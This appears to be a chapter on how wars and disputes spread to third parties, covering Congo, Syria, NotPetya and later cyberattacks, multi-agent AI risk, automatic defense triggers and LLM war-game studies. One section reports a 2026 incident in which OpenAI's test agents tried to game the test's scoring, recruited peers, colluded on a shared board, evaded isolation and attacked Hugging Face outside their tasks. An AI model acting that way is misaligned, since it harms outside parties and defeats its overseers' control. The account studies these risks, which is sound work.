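König and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate what would have happened if some groups had left the war. In one version the remaining groups kept their allies and enemies, and in another they could change them.

| Groups removed | Their share of the fighting | Fall in total fighting, ties fixed | Fall in total fighting, ties can change |
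|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's army | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| All 29 foreign groups | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Rwanda, Uganda and their associates | 34% | 46% | 33% |

König and colleagues present the 41 percent figure as a sign that foreign intervention drove the war. But when the simulations held alliances and enmities fixed, removing the foreign groups reduced the fighting by no more than those groups' own share of it. The further reduction came from letting these ties change, which gave the remaining groups eight fewer enmities and eight more alliances. Letting ties change also made removing Rwanda, Uganda and their associates less effective, because the remaining groups became more hostile to one another. The simulations therefore give only weak support to the idea that outsiders made the Congolese fight one another more.

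In König and colleagues' model, making peace between two enemies reduces total fighting by more than their direct clashes account for. Ending the enmity between Rwanda and the Congolese army reduces it by 6 percent, although clashes between the two were only 1 percent of the violence. Turning every enmity into neutrality reduces total fighting by 65 percent. An arms embargo that makes fighting ten times as costly for the RCD faction that Rwanda backed reduces it by only 3 percent, because other groups fight more. All these figures depend on the disputed estimates.

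### Why secret support can keep a war limited

Outside support makes many civil wars longer and bloodier, but it can also keep the backers from fighting each other. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that governments often intervene covertly to control escalation. A rival usually detects the intervention, but as long as neither side admits it in public, the rival's leaders face less pressure at home to retaliate. Hiding the intervention also suggests that the intervening state wants to keep the war limited. Carson finds that rivals often help keep the secret.

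His best example comes from the Korean War, which was also an international war. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings, and Stalin kept them away from the front so that none would be captured. American intelligence knew about them, but the government said nothing, partly because it feared the public would demand a wider war.

Governments have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a violation of international law or an unpopular policy. Even if Carson is right that secrecy keeps backers from fighting each other, it may also make intervention easier and so lead to more civil wars with foreign backers.

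### Syria

Syria's civil war began in 2011 and drew in the forces of several rival states. Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah fought for President Bashar al-Assad, and Russia began bombing his opponents in September 2015. The United States secretly armed some rebels and fought the Islamic State alongside Kurdish-led forces. Turkey backed other rebels and sent troops against the Islamic State and those Kurdish-led forces.

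Russia and the United States never went to war over Syria. Russia's denial of involvement helped them avoid it in February 2018, when several hundred fighters, including Russians working for the Wagner company, attacked a post with American troops near Deir ez-Zor. American officers called the Russian command, which said its soldiers were not involved. American aircraft and artillery then killed perhaps a hundred or more of the attackers. Because Russia had disowned them, it could accept the loss without retaliating.

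Turkey made a similar choice two years later, after an air strike killed more than 30 of its soldiers in Idlib province. Russian planes were operating there and may have taken part in the strike, but Turkey blamed only the Syrian government and attacked its forces. A week later, Turkey agreed on a ceasefire with Russia.

Much of the intervention was public, however, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The telephone line the American officers used was part of a public agreement from October 2015 to prevent accidents in the air. The two countries' forces also mostly operated in different parts of Syria. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, neither government could deny it, yet Russia responded with economic sanctions. Turkey's membership in NATO gave Russia a strong reason not to use force.

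Israel and Iran avoided open war over Syria for years, although Israel regularly bombed Iranian and Hezbollah targets there. Israel often declined to confirm individual strikes, which helped avoid escalation. In April 2024 an air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus killed two Iranian generals. Israel did not officially claim this attack either, but the target was too prominent for Iran to ignore. Two weeks later Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country from Iranian territory. Assad fell in December 2024, and Israel sent troops into southern Syria. By June 2025 Israel and Iran were at war. DW notes that in 2025 Israel was simultaneously a party to conflicts in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran, and with the Houthis.

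## Cyberattacks that spread to third parties

A cyberattack on one country can damage companies and hospitals in dozens of others that nobody chose as targets, and it may even harm the attackers' own country. In the wars described so far, somebody decided to bring in each additional country, if only by invading it.

### How damage leaves the target country

Most programs update themselves over the internet. An attacker who breaks into a software company can therefore send malware (hostile code) to all its customers at once, and their computers install it because it comes from a trusted supplier. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) examines seven attacks that exploited this kind of trust, in fields from retail to healthcare. Updates can also spread damage without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike mistakenly sent out a faulty update that crashed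 about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Malware also crosses borders inside multinational companies. An office in the target country often shares a network with headquarters and factories elsewhere, so malware that enters through the office can reach all of them. A company whose computers are not infected can still lose money if an important supplier stops delivering.

### NotPetya

In 2017 Russia was backing separatists in a war in eastern Ukraine. Most companies in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. By mid-April, hackers had broken into the program's maker and hidden a back door in its updates. That month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many companies had not installed it.

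On June 27 the hackers used the back door to release the malware now known as NotPetya. It spread using the leaked tool and also collected passwords, which let it enter computers that had the fix. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the hackers had kept no record of the keys.

NotPetya entered the American drug company Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), an opinion of the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division. The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the country's largest oil producer, Rosneft.

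The NotPetya attack forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while its staff handled most of the cargo by hand. The attack disrupted loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines, and the food company Mondelez had trouble shipping its products.

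Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the attack. Britain, the United States and Australia publicly did the same in mid-February 2018, almost eight months after it. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* attributes the attack to the Russian military and describes Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets. Russia denied involvement. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks, but the charges have not gone to trial.

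### What the attack cost, and who paid

The most quoted estimate of the worldwide damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg, but officials published no breakdown. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) gives a smaller figure with a clearer basis: $1.8 billion, the sum of the costs that eight listed companies had reported. Merck accounted for about $670 million, FedEx for $400 million, Maersk for $300 million and Mondelez for $180 million.

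Even these figures depend on what a company counts. Merck's $670 million covers only 2017, whereas K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023) puts Merck's insurance claim at more than $1.4 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues then identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight companies, and compared how their profits changed after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The comparison is fairly reliable because a company that shipped with Maersk had no influence over whether Maersk's Ukrainian office used M.E.Doc.

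Compared with similar firms, the customers' yearly operating profits fell by 1.3 percent of their assets, or about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. The estimate is uncertain because, within the margin of error, the fall in profits could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 percent of assets.

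Profits did not fall significantly at the customers of the eight companies' direct customers, or at the eight companies' suppliers. Affected direct customers drew on their cash and bank credit to keep up investment and employment, which may have helped to stop the losses from spreading further. Direct customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit did not lose profits.

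The direct losses and the customers' losses total $9.1 billion, but this doesn't confirm the White House figure. The study left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, private firms, hospitals and government agencies, so it excluded most of the intended victims.

A customer with many suppliers can cope when one of them fails, but extra computer connections give malware more ways in, because one open connection is enough to infect a computer. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its computer systems.

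### Viasat and later attacks

On February 24, 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They got into the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. By Viasat's account, this cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

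In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. The connections stayed down for several weeks, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, but the turbines kept running automatically. Power Technology reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability.

Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) think the hackers may have wanted only to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. They also suggest that the hackers limited themselves to damage that a factory reset could repair, to reduce the risk of escalation. This is possible, but wiping a modem's memory remotely is also much easier than destroying the modem.

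Other attacks have hit NATO members deliberately. In July 2022 hackers shut down many of the Albanian government's online services, and Albania blamed Iran. In late December 2025 hackers attacked more than thirty Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant, but power and heat stayed on. Polish officials blamed Russia.

An attack that severely damages third parties isn't necessarily the work of a state. One of the costliest recent attacks to spread through suppliers, apart from the 2026 intrusions by AI agents covered in the next section, was apparently criminal. In August 2025 hackers entered the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover through one of its IT contractors, according to WeLiveSecurity. The company stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such events, estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion and affected more than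 5,000 organizations.

### Why nobody answered with force

The United States called NotPetya the most destructive cyberattack in history, but neither it nor any other country harmed by the attack responded with force. One possible reason is that attribution took until February 2018. By then most companies had repaired their systems, and retaliation would have looked more like aggression than self-defense. Russia's intentions were also unclear, because the attack looked like a crime and damaged Russian companies. Nobody is known to have died, and governments had not agreed how much damage would justify a military response. The table compares NotPetya with two attacks from 2022.

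| Attack | Was the damage outside Ukraine intended? | Time until outside governments publicly blamed a state | Known deaths | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Probably not | Almost eight months | None | Sanctions and criminal charges |
| Viasat, 2022 | Probably not | Eleven weeks | None | Public condemnation |
| Albania, 2022 | Yes | Less than eight weeks, by Albania itself | None | Albania broke off relations with Iran |

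Albania knew within two months who had attacked it and that the attack was deliberate, but it still didn't use force. Slow attribution and unclear intent may have made restraint easier after NotPetya, but they evidently weren't necessary for it. A nuclear-armed attacker wasn't necessary either, since Iran has no nuclear weapons. Nobody died in any of the three cases, which is a plausible explanation for the restraint, but three cases can't show that deaths would have changed the outcome.

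NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its mutual defense clause. Its members have never said how much damage this would take, and they decide case by case, according to their 2021 communiqué (quoted in The Register, 2021). In it, they also recognized that several attacks might together amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) calls this the most important change, because an attacker can no longer assume that a series of small attacks is safe if each one stays below the threshold.

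If an alliance set a precise threshold, attackers would know how much damage they could do without risking war. A vague threshold avoids this and lets members stay out without openly breaking a promise, but an attacker may misjudge it. Defensive alliances have the same problem with conventional attacks, though it is usually easier to tell whether an army has crossed a border.

The lack of a threshold only partly explains these cases, because a government that wanted to retaliate could have argued that the attack was serious enough or acted alone in self-defense. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but decided against it. Governments also had less drastic ways to respond. The United States imposed sanctions on the GRU in March 2018, partly over NotPetya. In July 2025, NATO condemned further Russian cyber activity and committed to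 invest in its defenses (NATO, 2025).

States have occasionally used force against hackers. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza from which it said Hamas was conducting cyberattacks. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire that weekend, so the cyberattacks did not bring a new party into the fighting.

### Whether NotPetya was an act of war

The question reached the courts because property insurance usually excludes war. Merck's policies did not cover damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers argued that "hostile" applied to any government action meant to do harm. Many settled with Merck, but eight continued to dispute roughly $700 million.

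In May 2023 the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division ruled for Merck. The judges held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian software company and its civilian customers, whoever ordered it. They did not decide whether Russia was responsible and declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

Earlier courts had sometimes applied war exclusions to accidental damage. In one case the judges discussed, an aircraft over Vietnam dropped a flare that drifted onto a milk-processing plant and set it on fire. The owner lost its claim because the flare was part of a military operation. The lack of intent to harm Merck therefore did not settle its case by itself. It mattered more that the judges saw NotPetya as outside any armed conflict. According to Fortune (2018), the White House had instead described the attack as part of Russia's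 effort to destabilize Ukraine and a sign of Russia's role in the "ongoing conflict" there.

The ruling is limited evidence on whether NotPetya was an act of war in any wider sense, because New Jersey courts must interpret insurance exclusions narrowly. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Mondelez, which had sued its insurer, Zurich, over a $100 million claim, settled in 2022. In August 2022, before the ruling and both settlements, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the most serious state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies, even if no war was under way.

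### What separates damage from war

NotPetya was not contagion in the sense defined earlier, since nothing suggests that it made any other state more likely to go to war. Malware can spread between computers without any further human decision, but a war gains a new party only when a government decides to fight or to attack another state. NotPetya infected thousands of computers in minutes, while governments took months to agree on whom to blame. The damage spread through connections between companies, which did not oblige any government to fight or offer it territory.

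Third parties sometimes choose to get involved after a cyberattack. When the Viasat network failed, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for help, and his company SpaceX supplied satellite internet through Starlink. Ukrainian forces later used Starlink to direct drone strikes. Kerttunen and colleagues note that this raised the question of whether commercial satellites had become legitimate military targets.

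Damage could still give a government a strong enough reason to go to war. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* describes how NotPetya cut off Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, from its surgery, cardiology and radiology systems for about a week. If many patients had died, the American government would have faced pressure to respond long before it could be sure who was responsible or whether they had meant to hit an American hospital.

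## How conflict could spread among AI agents that share a principal or a model

AI agents fall between malware, which spreads by itself, and governments, which decide whether to fight. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that repeatedly plans a step toward a goal, acts and observes the result. It acts for a principal (a person, firm or state) but can take many actions before the principal looks at any of them.

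Most disputes between agents would concern contracts, prices or access to data, not territory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. This includes legal disputes and the depletion of shared resources as well as war. As in the bargaining model, the parties waste something they could have divided.

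### One principal with many agents

Suppose two firms each use ten agents, and every agent of one firm deals with every agent of the other. One pair gets into a dispute over a late delivery. If each firm then orders all its agents to stop trading with the other, the dispute spreads from one pair to all hundred. Neither firm has to persuade its other agents to take part, whereas a state at war has to persuade its allies.

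Agents that share a principal need only a new instruction to join a conflict, and states have no exact counterpart to this. Britain's declaration of war in 1914 also put Canada and Australia at war, but their governments still decided how many troops to send and needed months to raise them.

The dispute is still only between the two firms, but it may now affect others. Germany's port at Tsingtao put a European war within Japan's reach in 1914. Similarly, a firm that fights through its agents in many markets brings the dispute to other firms there, which may lose business or see a chance to gain some.

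### One base model behind rival agents

A base model is a trained AI model on which many separate agents are built. Few organizations can afford to train the best ones, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Two rivals may therefore use agents with the same base model. If both agents receive the same false report of an attack, both may treat it as real. Such agents could be more alike than the general staffs of 1914, which shared a mistaken belief in quick offensives but had their own officers and plans.

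Suppose ten agents serve ten different principals, and each has a 20 percent chance of responding with hostility to an ambiguous message. The table compares agents that always react independently, agents that always react identically, and agents that react identically half the time and independently the rest.

| | Independent | Identical half the time | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number that react | 2 | 2 | 2 |
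| Chance that at least one reacts | 89% | 55% | 20% |
| Chance that at least five react | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten react | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 20% |

The average is the same in every column, so a principal who tested one agent at a time would see no difference. Identical agents are far more likely than independent ones to all react, but also far more likely not to react at all. Independent agents are therefore more dangerous if a single hostile act is enough to start a cascade, as in Watts's model when thresholds are low, while identical agents are more dangerous if it takes five.

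If ten agents reacted to the same message at the same time, their reactions would have a common cause rather than spreading from one agent to another. Someone who saw only the dates could not distinguish this from contagion.

### Experiments on correlated errors

Real language models fall between the extremes in the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. For 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

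Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Rivals' agents may therefore misread the same message in the same way even if the rivals buy from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75 percent would get none. When each firm used a model drawn at random from a set, the figure was about 20 percent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some firms probably drew the same model, so the 20 percent doesn't measure shared error alone.

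Models made similar mistakes in other tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all of them got wrong. On some of these, the models agreed about as often as they would by chance, while on others they all chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

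A principal who asks several models whether a rival's move is hostile may therefore get the same mistake several times. However, some of the shared mistakes may come from the tests themselves, because people who write multiple-choice tests choose wrong answers that look plausible, and human candidates often pick the same ones. The experiments tested knowledge and hiring, not disputes, so the claim that agents would join conflicts together is an inference from their results. War games played by language models, which the next section covers, come closer to testing it.

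### Failures that pass from agent to agent

Agents can also influence one another directly. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether a model could still answer factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which harmful instructions planted in one agent spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so doubling the network added little to the time needed to infect it.

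These experiments show that errors and planted instructions can spread between agents, but they did not test whether conflict can. Elsewhere in their report, Hammond and colleagues forecast that networks of AI agents will be larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones, and argue that agents with the same base model will share its weaknesses.

The Australian government funded two reports that classify failures among AI agents. In one, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that belong to one organization. They distinguish cascading failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same input. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them.

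In the later report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to agents of different organizations. They argue that interactions between these agents can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address. Both reports are frameworks for analyzing risk and don't establish how often agents would spread a conflict.

### The Hugging Face incident

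In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared system. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

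They did so because they mistakenly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the answers the agents had already worked out would have passed. The error spread partly because many agents had read the same paper about the test and reasoned alike, and it also helped that they repeated the claim to one another.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours of one agent's report of an early success, though some may have helped only briefly. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They said they joined because it would help the group's research and because they wanted to help their "peers".

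The group had also developed a way of assigning work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Before the attack, it had made some agents "recruiters", which persuaded agents nearing the end of their time to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. A state usually has to offer other states something in return for joining a war, but many of these agents accepted a loss for the group's benefit.

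About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages immediately, and suggests that they shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But it's unclear from the incident how much the common model mattered, because there were no agents from unrelated models to compare them with. The agents also had similar goals, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

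The 90 percent figure also applies only to agents that were already communicating. No more than a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack. Sharing a model was therefore not enough to make an agent join, and contact with the group seems to have been essential.

These figures are approximate. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from the report. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part.

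All the attacking agents had the same principal, OpenAI, which had no quarrel with Hugging Face and had not ordered the attack, so this was not a war between principals. No other company took sides. The attack was more like a raid on a neighboring country by soldiers acting without orders. Such a raid can start a war if the neighbor holds the soldiers' government responsible, but Hugging Face responded by locking the agents out.

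### How the same links could contain a conflict

A common principal can also end a dispute. If two of its agents are fighting over the same resource, it can order both to stop. The United States had to persuade Israel not to retaliate against Iraq in 1991, and Israel could have refused. An agent that follows its instructions can't refuse, though the July incident shows that agents don't always follow them.

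When the agents belong to two rival principals, one order from each principal is enough to stop all hundred disputes in the earlier example, whereas twenty agents would have to agree if each decided for itself. Stopping first is also less risky than it was for Russia in July 1914, when an army that stood down would have needed weeks to mobilize again. A principal can restart its agents almost at once if its rival keeps fighting. But the rival can too, so a pause by either side doesn't prove that it will keep the peace.

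Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents with the same base model could also find it easier to reason about each other, and one of their small experiments gives this limited support. They simulated vehicles making way for an emergency vehicle. When one driving agent had been trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Agents without this training failed in 2 of 40. But both drivers wanted the same result, whereas rivals would also have reasons to mislead each other.

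Even shared errors could prevent some fights. In the bargaining example near the start, two states failed to agree because they forecast a third state's actions differently. If both relied on agents that made the same forecast, they could agree on a bargain even if the forecast was wrong. One of them might lose territory because of the mistake, but they would avoid a war over it. This would work only if the agents had the same information, and they might not, because each state could still have secrets about its own strength.

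Similar agents might reveal some of those secrets safely. Hammond and colleagues discuss theoretical work in which a party discloses private information only if guaranteed that this won't leave it worse off. Such disclosure can make new agreements possible, and AI systems might manage it more easily than governments because others can inspect their code. But agents that trust one another too readily might also collude against the people they represent. In the July incident, copies cooperated very effectively on something their principal had not allowed.

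Isolation can stop a conflict from reaching agents not yet involved, but only if it closes every channel. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, but by July 8 agents in the new test were communicating again through the same kind of system.

Shutting agents down worked better. Early on July 12, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main attack coordinators METR had identified. METR could not establish why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers the next day. Unlike soldiers who have lost their commanders, agents that have stopped running cannot continue an attack.

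The company that supplies a base model may be able to suspend or correct agents on both sides of a dispute, a power that no outsider has over two armies. It can't do this if the principals run their own copies of the model, and rivals that fear such interference would have a reason to run their own.

How easily a conflict among agents can be stopped depends on who controls them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations in their 2026 report: one organization governs every agent, several organizations accept common rules, or agents meet on public networks with no central authority. When one organization governs every agent, it can order them all to stop. Conflicts between principals arise in the other two situations, where stopping every agent requires either cooperation between the rivals or help from a company that supplies them both.

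## Automatic defense commitments and the speed of escalation

A government that has promised to defend an ally can still decide after an attack that the war isn't worth fighting. An automatic trigger removes that choice by having a machine carry out the commitment as soon as a set condition occurs. No known defense treaty works this way, but the Soviet Union built something close to it for nuclear retaliation. Firms could also give their AI agents a standing rule to stop dealing with anyone who cuts off one of the firm's partners.

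### Why an automatic promise is more believable

In the earlier example of collective security, an aggressor attacked if it thought other states were less than 20 percent likely to fight. If a guarantor would rather stay out, the chance that it will fight may be below that figure. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris. If a machine responds regardless of what the guarantor wants at the time, the chance could be close to 100 percent. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear threats to two drivers speeding toward each other, where one can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

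In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated threats more believable. In their first experiment, 800 British citizens read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO countries used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would. The computer group put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20 percent, compared with 11).

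Two further experiments, one on 117 members of Parliament, used wording that put less emphasis on the computer's role. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence from the three experiments somewhat inconsistent. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real opponent might doubt that. In these experiments, the attacker made the threat to keep Estonia's allies out. Automation could therefore help an aggressor keep a war local as well as help its victim deter one.

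### The cost of a false alarm

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning on. An automatic trigger connected to the same system would have acted on the false warning.

Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of being attacked each year, and an automatic guarantee cuts this to 0.5 percent. The guarantee then makes war less likely only if false alarms trigger it in fewer than 1.5 percent of years. Each additional guarantee adds its own risk of a false alarm. If ten guarantees each had a 1 percent chance of being triggered by a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one being triggered would be almost 10 percent.

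### A chain of four commitments

Suppose country A seems to have attacked B. C has promised to defend B, D to defend A, E to defend C, and F to defend D. C attacks A, so D enters the war against C, E against D, and F against E. If each commitment takes the same time to take effect, the whole chain takes four times that long. People can stop it only if they notice what is happening, agree on a response and order a halt before it ends.

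| Delay at each step | Time for all four | Entries before a halt, if people need one day | Entries before a halt, if people need ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 days | 0 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 40 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 | 4 |

A delay of one day is short for governments that have to consult each other. A delay of ten minutes is enough only if an officer with authority to switch the system off is already watching it. With a delay of five seconds, even that officer would be too late. Slower escalation gives people a chance to intervene, but they may not use it well, as the week of declarations of war in 1914 showed.

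People can also refuse to fight. In the data described earlier, states honored 41 percent of their defense pacts. In a chain of four such pacts, if each state decided independently, all four would keep their promises only about 3 percent of the time. Allies may be more reliable than this, since the data leave out the attacks they deterred, but even if each kept its promise 80 percent of the time, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time. If machines carried out the four commitments instead, and each worked 99 percent of the time, all four would be carried out 96 percent of the time.

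A single human decision can interrupt the chain, but how much it prevents depends on where in the chain it comes. If C's government takes two days to decide, the chain pauses before anyone has joined. If only F's government decides for itself, three countries have already joined after fifteen seconds. F can stay out of the war, but it can't undo those entries.

### The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010

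The financial market crash of May 6, 2010 provides measurements of automated systems reacting to one another. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the crash. The crash centered on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

That afternoon a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

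| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program begins selling |
| About 2:41 | High-frequency traders start to sell what they have bought |
| About 2:44 | They pass contracts rapidly among themselves because few others are buying |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilize |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, according to the official report excerpted in Mother Jones (2010). Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the stock market lost around $1 trillion within minutes.

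The spiral took more than thirteen minutes to build, and a five-second pause stopped it in the E-Mini market. The pause was automatic and too short for people to confer. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the pause gave buyers time to return, and that the fund's program then kept selling as the market rose. But the pause covered only the E-Mini. Buyers were also disappearing from the market for individual shares, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

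States would find such a pause harder to arrange because no institution can stop every army the way one exchange could stop all trading in the E-Mini. States also couldn't undo missile strikes afterwards, as exchanges did when they canceled many of the worst trades.

The regulators found no market manipulation in 2010. Five years later, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. An enemy could similarly try to trigger an automatic defense commitment with false signals.

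### Language models in conflict games

An automatic trigger can be a simple fixed rule, but a government might also use a language model to judge whether an attack has occurred or to recommend a response. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Thunderforge, an American military program that uses language models to help plan operations under human oversight.

In an influential early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models play all eight countries in a simulation, choosing among 27 kinds of action over 14 days. All five models escalated, occasionally to nuclear attack, though they are now several generations old. People may also escalate as a crisis develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in crisis exercises, and both groups generally chose more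 severe actions in the second round than in the first.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each period, every agent chose whether to attack or do nothing. Each agent's best outcome was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, 20 with each of four models.

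| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that could send public messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. With two agents, 35 percent of games stayed peaceful. If the agents decided independently, each held back with a probability of about 59 percent (the square root of 0.35). Three such agents would all hold back about 21 percent of the time, so about 79 percent of games would end in war, very close to the 81.3 percent Chupilkin observed.

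This calculation treats the four models as alike, but they behaved very differently. The 65 percent figure comes from two-agent games with no messages and no announced end. In those games, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked, while 19 of the 20 games between GPT-5 agents ended in war. Repeating the calculation for each model and averaging the results gives about 71 percent. The remaining ten-point gap suggests that a third agent made some models more aggressive, chiefly Sonnet, which went to war in 6 of its 20 three-agent games.

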